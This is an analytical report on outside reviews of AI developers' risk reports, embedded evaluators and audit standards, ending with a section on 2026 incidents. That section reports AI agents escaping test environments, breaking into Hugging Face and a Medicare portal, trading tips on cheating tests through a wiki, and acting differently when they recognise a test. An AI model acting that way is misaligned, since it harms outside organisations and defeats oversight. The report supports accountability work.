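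Anthropic also needed to link a model's abilities to the risk of a catastrophe. Suppose there was a 40% chance that the model could replace an entry-level researcher, and a reader would accept a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe as very low. For the overall risk to be very low, the chance of catastrophe if the model had that ability would have to be below one in 4,000. Anthropic gave no such estimate because it based its rating on the model lacking the ability.

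In Anthropic's defence, the survey used a cautious threshold. A model that could replace one junior researcher would still be far from automating a whole laboratory, so the chance of the more dangerous ability must have been lower than the survey's answers implied. METR replied that full automation might not be necessary, because progress could still speed up enormously if AI systems wrote the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction. METR also wanted Anthropic to argue explicitly that automated AI research would become dangerous before automated research in other fields, such as biology.

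### Agreeing with the rating but not the argument

METR still accepted that the risk was very low, but said it would "likely disagree" with that conclusion on the evidence in the Risk Report alone. Anthropic had privately shared other helpful evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes, but METR did not consider this sufficient either. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field of research in the months since its release.

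The public record is good evidence about what customers do with a model but weaker evidence about research inside Anthropic, where outsiders might not hear of a breakthrough for months. METR's own tests therefore probably deserve more weight in judging that research.

METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion in all three reviews. It graded each issue as minor, significant or critical. Critical meant serious enough to make METR reject the main conclusion, and it found no issues of that kind. The reviews so far have shown that METR can find weak arguments for conclusions that are probably true. It is not yet known whether METR would also recognise a false conclusion, because as far as anyone can tell it has not reviewed one.

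### What the reviews could not cover

An external review starts from the developer's own argument. Anthropic chose which risks to discuss, which employees to survey and which results to present, and METR commented on the resulting argument. METR often asked for more, but it could ask only about problems it had thought of.

METR's May review left out the Risk Report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons, one of which contained the most serious error found in that report so far. In February, Anthropic had rated the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible", citing filters that check conversations in real time. In August it disclosed the eleven-month gap, during which those filters had not been running on the platforms where contractors rate the model's answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to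 The Next Web. METR might not have caught this even if it had reviewed the section, because finding the gap would have required checking the systems themselves. The written argument looked sound, and Anthropic's own authors seem not to have known that one of its premises was false.

Anthropic also had some control over what METR published. In the pilot, it checked METR's text under a nondisclosure agreement, with an informal understanding that it would look only for confidential information. For the March and May reviews, it had a publication veto that covered the whole review. It never used the veto, and it made no redactions to the May review even though METR called its evidence inadequate. In March, METR reworded its description of one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model.

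Anthropic let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the reports, which limited the effect of the veto. If a review had then failed to appear, readers would have had reason to suspect the worst, as buyers do in Grossman's apple market. This safeguard gave readers less protection against a reviewer softening a sentence to avoid a dispute. There is no sign that METR did this, and METR said that Anthropic's check in the pilot had not changed its conclusions or tone. METR has also said that it wants to limit the company's control to redactions.

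### What Anthropic changed, and when

Anthropic revised both sabotage reports in response to METR. For the February Risk Report, METR expected Anthropic to clarify that an employee had never directly answered the main question, and to add the word "modest" to the description of the software improvements that employees had in mind. Omitting that word slightly overstated how strongly the survey counted against the model's abilities. METR (2026) still described these changes as expected in its May review, and it prepared a second version that assumed Anthropic would make them.

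Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), about Claude Mythos Preview, on April 7 and released a public list of corrections three days later. One correction clarified that red-teamers had tested a single key component of the company's monitoring system, not the whole system.

In March, METR urged Anthropic to find a more rigorous way to rule out dangerous abilities than surveying 16 employees. The August Risk Report included percentage scores on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Mowshowitz reports scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for the unreleased Model 2. These scores can distinguish one model from another, unlike the lowest answer in the survey, but they still need a defensible threshold. Anthropic may have developed the test for its own reasons rather than in response to METR.

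The reviews have been accurate as far as anyone can check, but they have had few consequences for Anthropic. Anthropic confirmed the two clearest factual errors, the checklist answer about training and the miscounted employee. But all three reviews appeared after the models they discussed were on sale, so none could have delayed a release. The pilot review took 69 days from its formal start to publication, the March review 29 days and the May review 63. By the time the public learned that Anthropic's argument about automated research was weak, the company had published its risk update on the more capable Mythos Preview, to which METR's conclusions did not apply.

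Earlier reviews might also reach different conclusions. For both reports on Opus 4.6, METR counted the model's uneventful weeks or months in public use as evidence of safety, which a reviewer working before release wouldn't have. METR said that without outside evidence, it would probably have demanded much more information from Anthropic. If the answers had been inadequate, it would have graded some issues as critical. An early review would therefore demand more from Anthropic, and a favourable one would be more convincing.

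### The August 2026 report

When Anthropic published its second Risk Report in August, the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not requested an external review. Mowshowitz wrote that in the Trust's position he would "at minimum" request one next time. The report does contain a review by Claude, which raised the concern that Anthropic might have trained its models in ways that made them look better on its alignment tests. It is useful for a company to publish that criticism, but Claude's review can't count as external because Claude is an Anthropic product.

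Outside commentators had to work from the public text and disagreed about what mattered most in it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) led with the unreleased model and reported that recent cybersecurity incidents had prompted the higher misalignment rating. The Next Web thought the gap in the biological weapons filters was more serious than either.

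Mowshowitz examined claim by claim Anthropic's argument, which listed eight ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, explained why each was unlikely, and concluded that the list was sufficient. He objected that Anthropic's readiness for the dangers it had prepared for is weak evidence that it is ready for one it didn't think of, and that a fairer test would use dangers it hadn't considered when designing its defences. He also questioned Anthropic's confidence that it would notice a misbehaving model, since it had discovered only in retrospect that its models had gained unintended internet access during tests. He found that Anthropic acknowledged a version of his objection in several places but left its conclusion unchanged.

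He agreed with the rating of "low", though. Anthropic's individual claims supported a rating of "very low", and the company had chosen the higher rating because it was less certain than before. But he found many of the detailed claims hard to evaluate as an outsider. A reviewer with METR's access could have asked for the evidence behind them, as METR did with the survey.

The next Risk Report will be the first since Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated research. In February, Anthropic used the survey to argue that this danger was still remote, so an external review of the same section would be especially valuable now.

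### Reviews of other developers

METR's external reviews have concentrated on Anthropic. Its June progress report gives the May review of Anthropic as the example of its "reviews of company risk assessments" (METR, 2026). For OpenAI, the report lists an evaluation in which METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. METR had also used an assurance checklist with OpenAI when it evaluated GPT-5, so the method can work at another company.

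Anthropic gets more public criticism of this kind than its rivals partly because it publishes more. As of March 2026, other leading developers had published nothing as structured as its risk reports for reviewers to examine, so a lack of critical reviews is not a sign that another company's reasoning is better. METR avoided this problem in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) by making its own assessment, covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, instead of waiting for a company to write one.

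## What assessors with inside access found, and what they could publish

A company can keep a subject out of an external review by leaving it out of its report. This is harder in an independent assessment, because the assessor chooses the question, asks for the evidence and reaches its own conclusion, whether or not the company has written about the subject. However, the company still controls most of the evidence. A reviewer can find a bad inference by reading a public document, but an assessor needs the company's data to find out how fast its research is moving.

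METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a plan to carry out such assessments regularly. METR would study the risk of losing control of AI across each company as a whole, rather than model by model, and combine the results into public reports on the industry.

### Four companies in one report

METR published its Frontier Risk Report, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, on May 19, 2026. It also gave each company a private report. METR needed a company's approval to publish that company's non-public evidence, but the companies had no editorial control over METR's conclusions.

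METR concluded that models at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start "minimal rogue deployments", according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. In a rogue deployment, an AI system runs without the company's permission for its own purposes, such as getting more computing power. The finding doesn't show that any of the models had started one.

No system card could have supported that conclusion, because each card covers only one company's models. Reporting on four companies together probably also made it easier for each to take part, since none would be the only one with bad news.

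### METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed

METR's next assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, examined a single company in more depth. It investigated how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on its assessment of Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score.

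METR estimated that this score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also considered other evidence and judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and that adding other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the lower number. The index may have understated the abilities of Anthropic's early models, exaggerating the acceleration. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests than Anthropic does, which would be a reason to prefer the higher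 figure.

METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. This guess relies partly on what employees said. In informal polls and interviews, those using Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

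A twelvefold gain in productivity and a twofold gain in progress could both be right. If AI made staff 12 times as fast at 55% of their work and no faster at the other 45%, they would finish the whole job about twice as fast. People may also overestimate how much AI helps them, which was one of METR's objections to Anthropic's earlier staff survey.

METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next twelve months, but it wasn't confident, because its understanding of several bottlenecks had changed more than once as it received more detailed information. An assessor who had stopped halfway would have published a different account and might not have known that anything was missing. The same risk applies to every assessment with less access than this one.

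### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR could disclose that Anthropic had used this right, and whether a finding depended heavily on redacted material. It could also state its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. METR's report includes a table of what it saw but could not discuss, such as important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

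METR said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to fit it together. Redacting such ambiguous evidence does more damage than redacting a single decisive number, because readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its accuracy in copying. Other experts who saw the evidence might interpret it differently, and even METR's own team disagreed to some extent. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

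The pattern of redactions fits the theory that companies stay silent to protect secrets. Rivals would value details of algorithmic progress and bottlenecks much more than the headline finding that Anthropic's research had sped up. But the redactions don't show that Anthropic will tolerate bad news. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public that same month, and some investors would welcome hearing that its research had doubled in speed. A finding that embarrassed Anthropic in front of investors as well as safety researchers would be a better test.

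Anthropic's Sam McCandlish called the redactions a trade-off. He thought the company had "made the right call" but said it was still weighing the pros and cons, ETV Bharat reports. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He wrote that in the coming weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of how fast it was progressing, including where it stood against its policy.

METR's investigation was also limited. Lorica points out that METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety, midway through the investigation and before METR had reached a conclusion on it. Unless someone can see that division, a company can't be held to a claim that it is giving safety more resources.

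### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version, which was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that the speedup behind one leading indicator was 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

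The public statement may have been literally true. However, Anthropic's policy treats a doubling as an early warning, so readers would want to know that the company was close to that threshold and unsure whether it had crossed it. The public wording omitted both facts. Outsiders learned them only because METR could compare the two versions and publish what it found. None of the studies that scored public documents could have made that comparison.

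METR gave its verdict on that part of the August report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the assessment. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". In three earlier reviews, METR had criticised Anthropic's reasoning but accepted its main conclusions. This time it also doubted a conclusion, and it had much better access to the evidence.

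### The September system card

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published on September 22, found no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. Six weeks later, METR said Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Most of the apparent contradiction probably comes from differences in the statements' definitions and in the models they covered.

METR's headline figure measures acceleration from all causes, while the card's definition counts only acceleration due to AI. If Anthropic used to make 100 units of progress a year and now makes 200, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI adds 80 units and progress without it would be 120. The acceleration due to AI is then 1.8 if we add the 80 units to the old rate, or about 1.7 if we divide 200 by 120. Both are below two, so METR's central estimates are consistent with the card's claim. The card also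 required the acceleration to be sustained, and METR had only about a year of faster growth to examine.

Differences in the models covered also matter. METR's data included unreleased systems codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively, so Model 4 may not have existed when Anthropic wrote the card. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in Anthropic's card for a Haiku model, to about 1.9. A trend measured over one year can shift a lot when its last two points are high.

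The date alone explains less. Six weeks is too short for the underlying rate of research to have changed much, although it was long enough for new results to arrive. Mowshowitz also gives the Opus 5.5 card's estimate of the speedup as at least 1.5, which doesn't rule out 2. METR's confidence interval also starts at 1.5.

So the measurements were close, and the two documents gave different impressions mostly because of their wording. Someone who read only the card would have thought that Anthropic was safely below its threshold, while someone who read METR's report would have thought that Anthropic had probably reached it. On the day the report was published, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that, from her reading of it and Anthropic's policy, Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

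Five days later Anthropic declared in its prospectus that it had met this threshold, but that didn't settle whether its next risk report must have an outside review. The declaration makes the public wording from August look too reassuring, but it doesn't prove METR right about July, because it rested partly on expectations about future models.

### Evaluators with desks at Anthropic

An eleven-week assessment covers one period, while embedded evaluators stay longer and see decisions as the company makes them. On September 12, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI CEO Sam Altman promised to do the same.

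Negotiations over the details were difficult. Both companies sought significant control over what the outsiders could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open. On October 14, METR published its own proposal, which asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication and disclosure of limits on access.

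Anthropic announced its terms the next day. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment. The evaluators do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work with its rivals, but it says it will generally try to share it, after internal approval, when an assessment really needs it.

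METR can publish its views on risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's prior approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction is excessive, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted text.

These terms are much stricter on Anthropic than those of the November assessment, which let it remove anything non-public. McCandlish said that the two projects were separate and that the assessment had begun well before the embedded scheme, so we can't judge the new contract by the old redactions. But if the evidence that Anthropic removed in November, such as its estimates of algorithmic progress, would fall into one of the new categories, the public might have to take the next report on trust as well.

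METR has the highest of three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August report, after a pilot review of the same subject in the previous report. The chapter covers the eleven-month filter gap, which gives SecureBio the most obvious reason of any reviewer to criticise Anthropic, so it is unfortunate that it needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review.

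### OpenAI's four assessors

On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo Research tests whether AI systems deceive their developers, Goodfire studies what happens inside models, and Transluce builds tools for examining how models behave. For each evaluation, OpenAI provides the access it thinks is needed, which can include source code, training data, monitoring systems, versions of a model saved during training, and talks with the staff responsible.

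*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms for Apollo in most detail. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. The team will examine whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, whether hard tests can provoke models to do so, whether models have tried it during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. Apollo will state which of these questions it couldn't assess.

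OpenAI can ask Apollo to leave out confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot request an omission merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that managers ignored a warning about a model. Apollo may be able to publish this if it finds the warning and the reply in company records, but if the exchange was spoken and left no record, OpenAI has to confirm it. When OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions.

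This rule protects OpenAI from offhand remarks that an outsider misunderstood, and it is easier to hold the company to a formal statement than to an anonymous quotation. But the most valuable thing an employee can tell an assessor is often something the company would rather not confirm. Readers could treat a refusal to confirm as a bad sign, as Grossman's buyers would, although OpenAI might also refuse because the information is confidential or because nobody knows whether it is true.

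METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. METR can set its own priorities within that run and search for failures that OpenAI's tests missed. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's systems for monitoring its models.

Goodfire's role is different because its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use it to make improvements. Goodfire will also publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, which may be useful for safety but gives the public less reason to believe OpenAI's reports.

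| Arrangement | Access | What the company can remove | Veto over publication | Payment and duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | Non-public information from four companies | Non-public evidence that it has not approved | No editorial control over conclusions | No payment; covered February and March 2026 |
| METR's November assessment of Anthropic | Internal data and about fifteen interviews | Any non-public information | METR could state its main conclusions freely | No payment, but free tokens; eleven weeks |
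| METR embedded at Anthropic | Close to that of an employee | Narrow categories agreed in advance | None | METR takes no payment for risk assessment; began in October 2026 |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of one report | Anything, since Anthropic must approve publication | Yes | One review, after an earlier pilot |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, records and staff | Confidential information, and unconfirmed statements by staff | None over findings that are merely unfavourable | Four months |

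### What critics and companies say about the contracts

Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI voluntarily chose good partners, but he argues that the scheme doesn't meet Altman's promise of evaluators with employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's earlier promise. Mowshowitz worries that the company is retreating to the weaker White House commitments, although he hopes the pilot will be a step towards employee-level access. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

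A practical defence of OpenAI's approach is that an assessor with a narrow question and the right records may learn more in four months than one with unrestricted access and no plan. But OpenAI helped choose the questions. If the most dangerous behaviour happened in a smaller training run, METR's first assessment could be excellent and still miss it.

Anthropic's broader scheme has the opposite problem. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He said that people with an employee's access also get an employee's volume of documents, and that a team of six could spend most of its time keeping up. He wanted Anthropic to add evaluators as its models become more capable. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was much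 more enthusiastic and called the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people had asked for. Both men work for companies that sell security services, so neither is neutral about how much outside testing the industry needs.

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Those examiners work on site because a bank knows more about its own risks than any outsider does. Anthropic concedes that the comparison is imperfect, and Krell noted that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners with decades of practice. A larger difference is that a bank can't choose its examiners or ask them to leave, while METR works at Anthropic at the company's invitation.

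That also limits what METR can do with a bad finding. It can publish, complain about a redaction or withdraw, but it can't fine anyone or order the company to stop training a model. The powers it has are still worthwhile, because readers would notice if it withdrew, but they work best against a company that cares what those readers think.

### Who pays, and who might hire whom

METR depends less on AI companies for money than most commercial auditors depend on their clients. NDTV reports that it is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its work. In an August funding update, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, enough to keep operating without any single company's goodwill. Its donors may have views of their own, and those who fund the study of catastrophic AI risk might be disappointed by a finding that the risk is very low.

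The companies do give METR free access and tokens (the units in which they sell use of their models), which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Anthropic says that an evaluator must have no stake in the company and must not depend on it financially or operationally. METR easily meets the financial requirement, but because its purpose is to study the newest models, it will always depend on the companies that own them. Bot Mutiny reports that METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access.

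The need for access could distort an assessment more than a fee would. An auditor that loses one client can replace the income with another, but only a handful of companies have models worth assessing at this level. If even two of them shut METR out, it would lose much of what it studies. It is reassuring that METR has so far been willing to say that Anthropic removed most of its best evidence and may have missed its own warning sign. It is less clear whether a smaller organisation would do the same.

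METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI and led the report on four companies, so one blind spot at METR could affect the public's view of most of the industry. Anthropic isolates the embedded team to reduce the risk of leaks. Even METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work, so fewer colleagues can check its reasoning.

Assessors and developers hire from the same pool of experts. During the November assessment, one member of METR's team was in talks with Anthropic about a job, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire refused, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites. The refusal is a good sign, but an assessor has an unusual reason to stay on good terms with a company that might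 one day buy it for billions.

Companies also have legitimate worries about assessors' security. In 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to access public models, and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. Still, an attacker who wanted several AI companies' secrets might find it easier to break into a nonprofit that works with all of them. Better security at the assessors would therefore weaken the companies' best argument for redaction. Experiments on who pays auditors suggest that the source of the fee matters a great deal, but AI assessors that refuse the fee are still dependent in other ways.

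### Where these arrangements stand on a scale of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues proposed AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lowest level, AAL-1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and take much of what the company tells them on trust. At higher levels, they see more, stay longer and rely less on the company's word. At AAL-4, they would check continuously and could catch a company that was actively trying to deceive them. The paper recommended AAL-1 as a starting point for developers of the most capable models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

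None of the current arrangements is quite an audit in their sense, because there is no agreed standard to check the companies against. On access and rigour, though, METR's November assessment is a strong example of AAL-1. It used far more private data than most outside work, but it lasted eleven weeks, involved few people and relied on data Anthropic supplied. Apollo's project at OpenAI belongs at the same level because of its fixed scope and short duration.

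METR's embedded team could reach AAL-2. Its members can look for documents themselves instead of waiting for the company to choose which ones to share, and they can compare what managers say with what staff are doing. This access might have exposed the gap in Anthropic's biological weapons filters sooner.

AAL-3 and AAL-4 are a long way off. An embedded evaluator uses the company's hardware and reads the company's logs, so a company could run a secret project on separate machines or remove records before the evaluator saw them. Detecting that might require independently measuring how much computing power the company uses and for what purpose. Anthropic's decision to drop the check on how it divides its computing power was therefore a loss, even though that check was much simpler than anything AAL-4 would need.

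The levels also help readers avoid expecting too much. If METR's embedded team reports that it found no serious problem at Anthropic, this will be good evidence against honest mistakes and carelessness, but weaker evidence against deliberate concealment. Carelessness explains most of the errors found so far better than concealment does.

### The case for a standards board

Each company currently negotiates its own terms with each assessor, and the differences are hard for outsiders to follow. Anthropic and OpenAI both talk about embedding evaluators, but one gives a team broad access to its internal systems and the other gives several teams access to selected material. A company could advertise "embedded evaluators" while agreeing to much weaker terms than either.

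An audit standards board could set common rules for the minimum access each level of assurance requires, the reasons a company may redact a report, and how long an assessor must wait before taking a job at a company it has assessed. It could also decide who is qualified to be an assessor, and investigate those who do the work badly. The rules would give assessors some protection, because an assessor such as METR could refuse a demand for a veto by pointing to a rule that binds its competitors too. Now, a company that dislikes one assessor's conditions can look for another with lower standards.

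A permanent board is better suited to AI than a fixed standard because it could replace tests that are no longer informative. The tests that Anthropic used to rule out automated research stopped being informative within months, but a checklist from early 2026 would still have required them. A board could also settle disputes about redactions. In November, Anthropic decided what was too sensitive to publish, and METR could only describe what was lost. A board could appoint someone with no ties to either organization to read the removed evidence and say publicly whether it supports the conclusions.

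One serious objection is that the board could end up representing the industry it was meant to discipline, because most people with enough expertise to sit on it have worked for an AI company, an assessor or a funder of assessors. Another is that rules written too early might favour whatever today's assessors know how to measure. A board could start with terms that are already clear enough to write down, such as conflicts of interest, publication rights and the disclosure of limits on access. It could leave the choice of technical tests to the assessors until there is better evidence about which work.

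## What the incidents of 2026 show about earlier reports

In 2026, AI agents from several companies got into other organisations' computer systems without permission. The companies then had to explain what happened and when they found out, so readers can compare those dates with the companies' earlier public statements.

### Who knew what, and when

In July, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers to look for the answers to their test. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and attributed it to an autonomous AI system. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer concerned about its own data. In its technical report of August 26, OpenAI wrote that it found evidence of its agents' involvement on July 20 and told Hugging Face the same day. OpenAI (2026) disclosed their involvement publicly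 on July 21.

OpenAI also had earlier warnings, according to the same technical report. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a store of software packages as a message board and reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. A second alert on July 5 led them to discover that agents had gained administrator control of the store. OpenAI took the store offline, blocked the flaws it had found and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. The agents got into Hugging Face four days later.

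The Australian case began in June, when OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent got around the blocks on a statistics portal run for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the dates from emails and texts that a minister released in November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, and OpenAI emailed the agency responsible on September 10. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach two weeks later, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

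Anthropic found three incidents of its own by searching its old test records. It began the search two days after OpenAI's announcement and had found all three by the following day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how, starting in April, Claude models attacked three real organisations while trying to solve hacking exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the contractor whose test environment it was using, had left the connection open.

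Starting in May, OpenAI agents also turned a little-used German wiki into a message board, where they swapped tips on cheating in tests. Two outside researchers discovered more than 15,000 of the agents' edits in late August. Reuters first reported the episode on September 4 and wrote that OpenAI officials had known for weeks (carried by NDTV as *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*). OpenAI acknowledged the episode the next day. Google also confirmed a May incident only in September, after press reports.

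| Incident | When it happened | Developer knew | Told those affected | Public learned of the developer's role | Who disclosed first | Days from incident to public | Days from knowledge to public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 20 | July 21 | Hugging Face, on July 16 | 10 | 1 |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10 | September 24 | Australia's prime minister | 97 | At least 43 |
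| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | July 23–24 | July 27 | July 30 | Anthropic | 91 to 120 | 6 or 7 |
| German wiki (OpenAI) | From May | Weeks before September 4 | – | September 4 | Researchers and Reuters | 96 to 126 | Weeks |

The Medicare dates are Australian, and each delay is counted from the first day of the incident. The total delays for Medicare and for Anthropic's earliest incident look similar, but they built up at different stages. Nearly all of Anthropic's delay came before it noticed anything. In the Medicare case, up to 54 days passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, at least 29 more before it told the agency, and 14 more before the public heard about it.

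The Australian government was responsible for much of the last two weeks. OpenAI's email went to a public inbox that officials checked once a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email*. The agency then graded the incident "low" impact, and its security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. The government's handling of the email does not excuse OpenAI for the 29 days.

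The time between a company learning of an incident and disclosing it is the best measure of its candour, while the time it took to learn of the incident shows how well it monitors its models. But judging companies only on how fast they disclose would favour those that never search their records. Anthropic's last column, for example, would have been empty if it had not searched.

### What the reports in force had said

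OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 "High" in cybersecurity in its system card, so a careful reader knew that the model could help find and exploit security flaws. But readers couldn't learn from a capability rating whether the company's own test environment could contain the model. GPT-5.6 Sol also played only a small part in the Hugging Face incident, in which most of the activity came from an internal research model. OpenAI said it had never intended to release that model, so no release called for a system card. At most, OpenAI may have covered it in its confidential summaries to California.

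OpenAI had considered the general danger, however. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, online by late May, includes loss of control among its risk tiers and has a section on reporting serious incidents to outsiders. The 2024 system card for OpenAI's o1 model had also described a small version of what happened in July. During a hacking exercise with a broken target, the model found a misconfigured service on the test machine and used it to get the answer.

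The clearest public warning was the finding about rogue deployments in METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 19. A reader of that report and the o1 system card should have expected roughly this kind of trouble, but could not have known that OpenAI's agents had already been leaving one another messages for a week.

Anthropic's reports gave readers less warning of what went wrong at the company. Its February report on sabotage was about a model with harmful aims of its own, but in the three incidents the models mostly attacked real systems because they thought those systems were part of an exercise. METR had warned in March about a different problem, that models could often recognise a test and behave well because of it. Mythos 5 considered whether it was on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the system's calendar showed 2026.

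Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That fairly describes Mythos 5's mistake but fits Opus 4.7 less well, because Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that its target was real, and this never led it to stop. Two weeks after giving that description, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk. Even if the models had no harmful aims, the incidents showed that Anthropic could miss serious misbehaviour for three months, and its earlier ratings had depended partly on its ability to notice such misbehaviour.

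The behaviour was also rare enough that an honest company could have missed it. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found the problem in six, or about one in 23,500. If every run independently carried that risk, a batch of 1,000 runs would have about a 4% chance of including at least one case, and Anthropic would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance. Four of the six cases came from one exercise, so the runs weren't independent and these figures are only a rough guide.

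A low rate of incidents can also mean a large number of them. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". If something similar happened once in ten million runs, there would be about 100 cases in every billion. A developer could truthfully describe such behaviour as extremely rare in a system card, but readers would still want to know how many government websites were affected.

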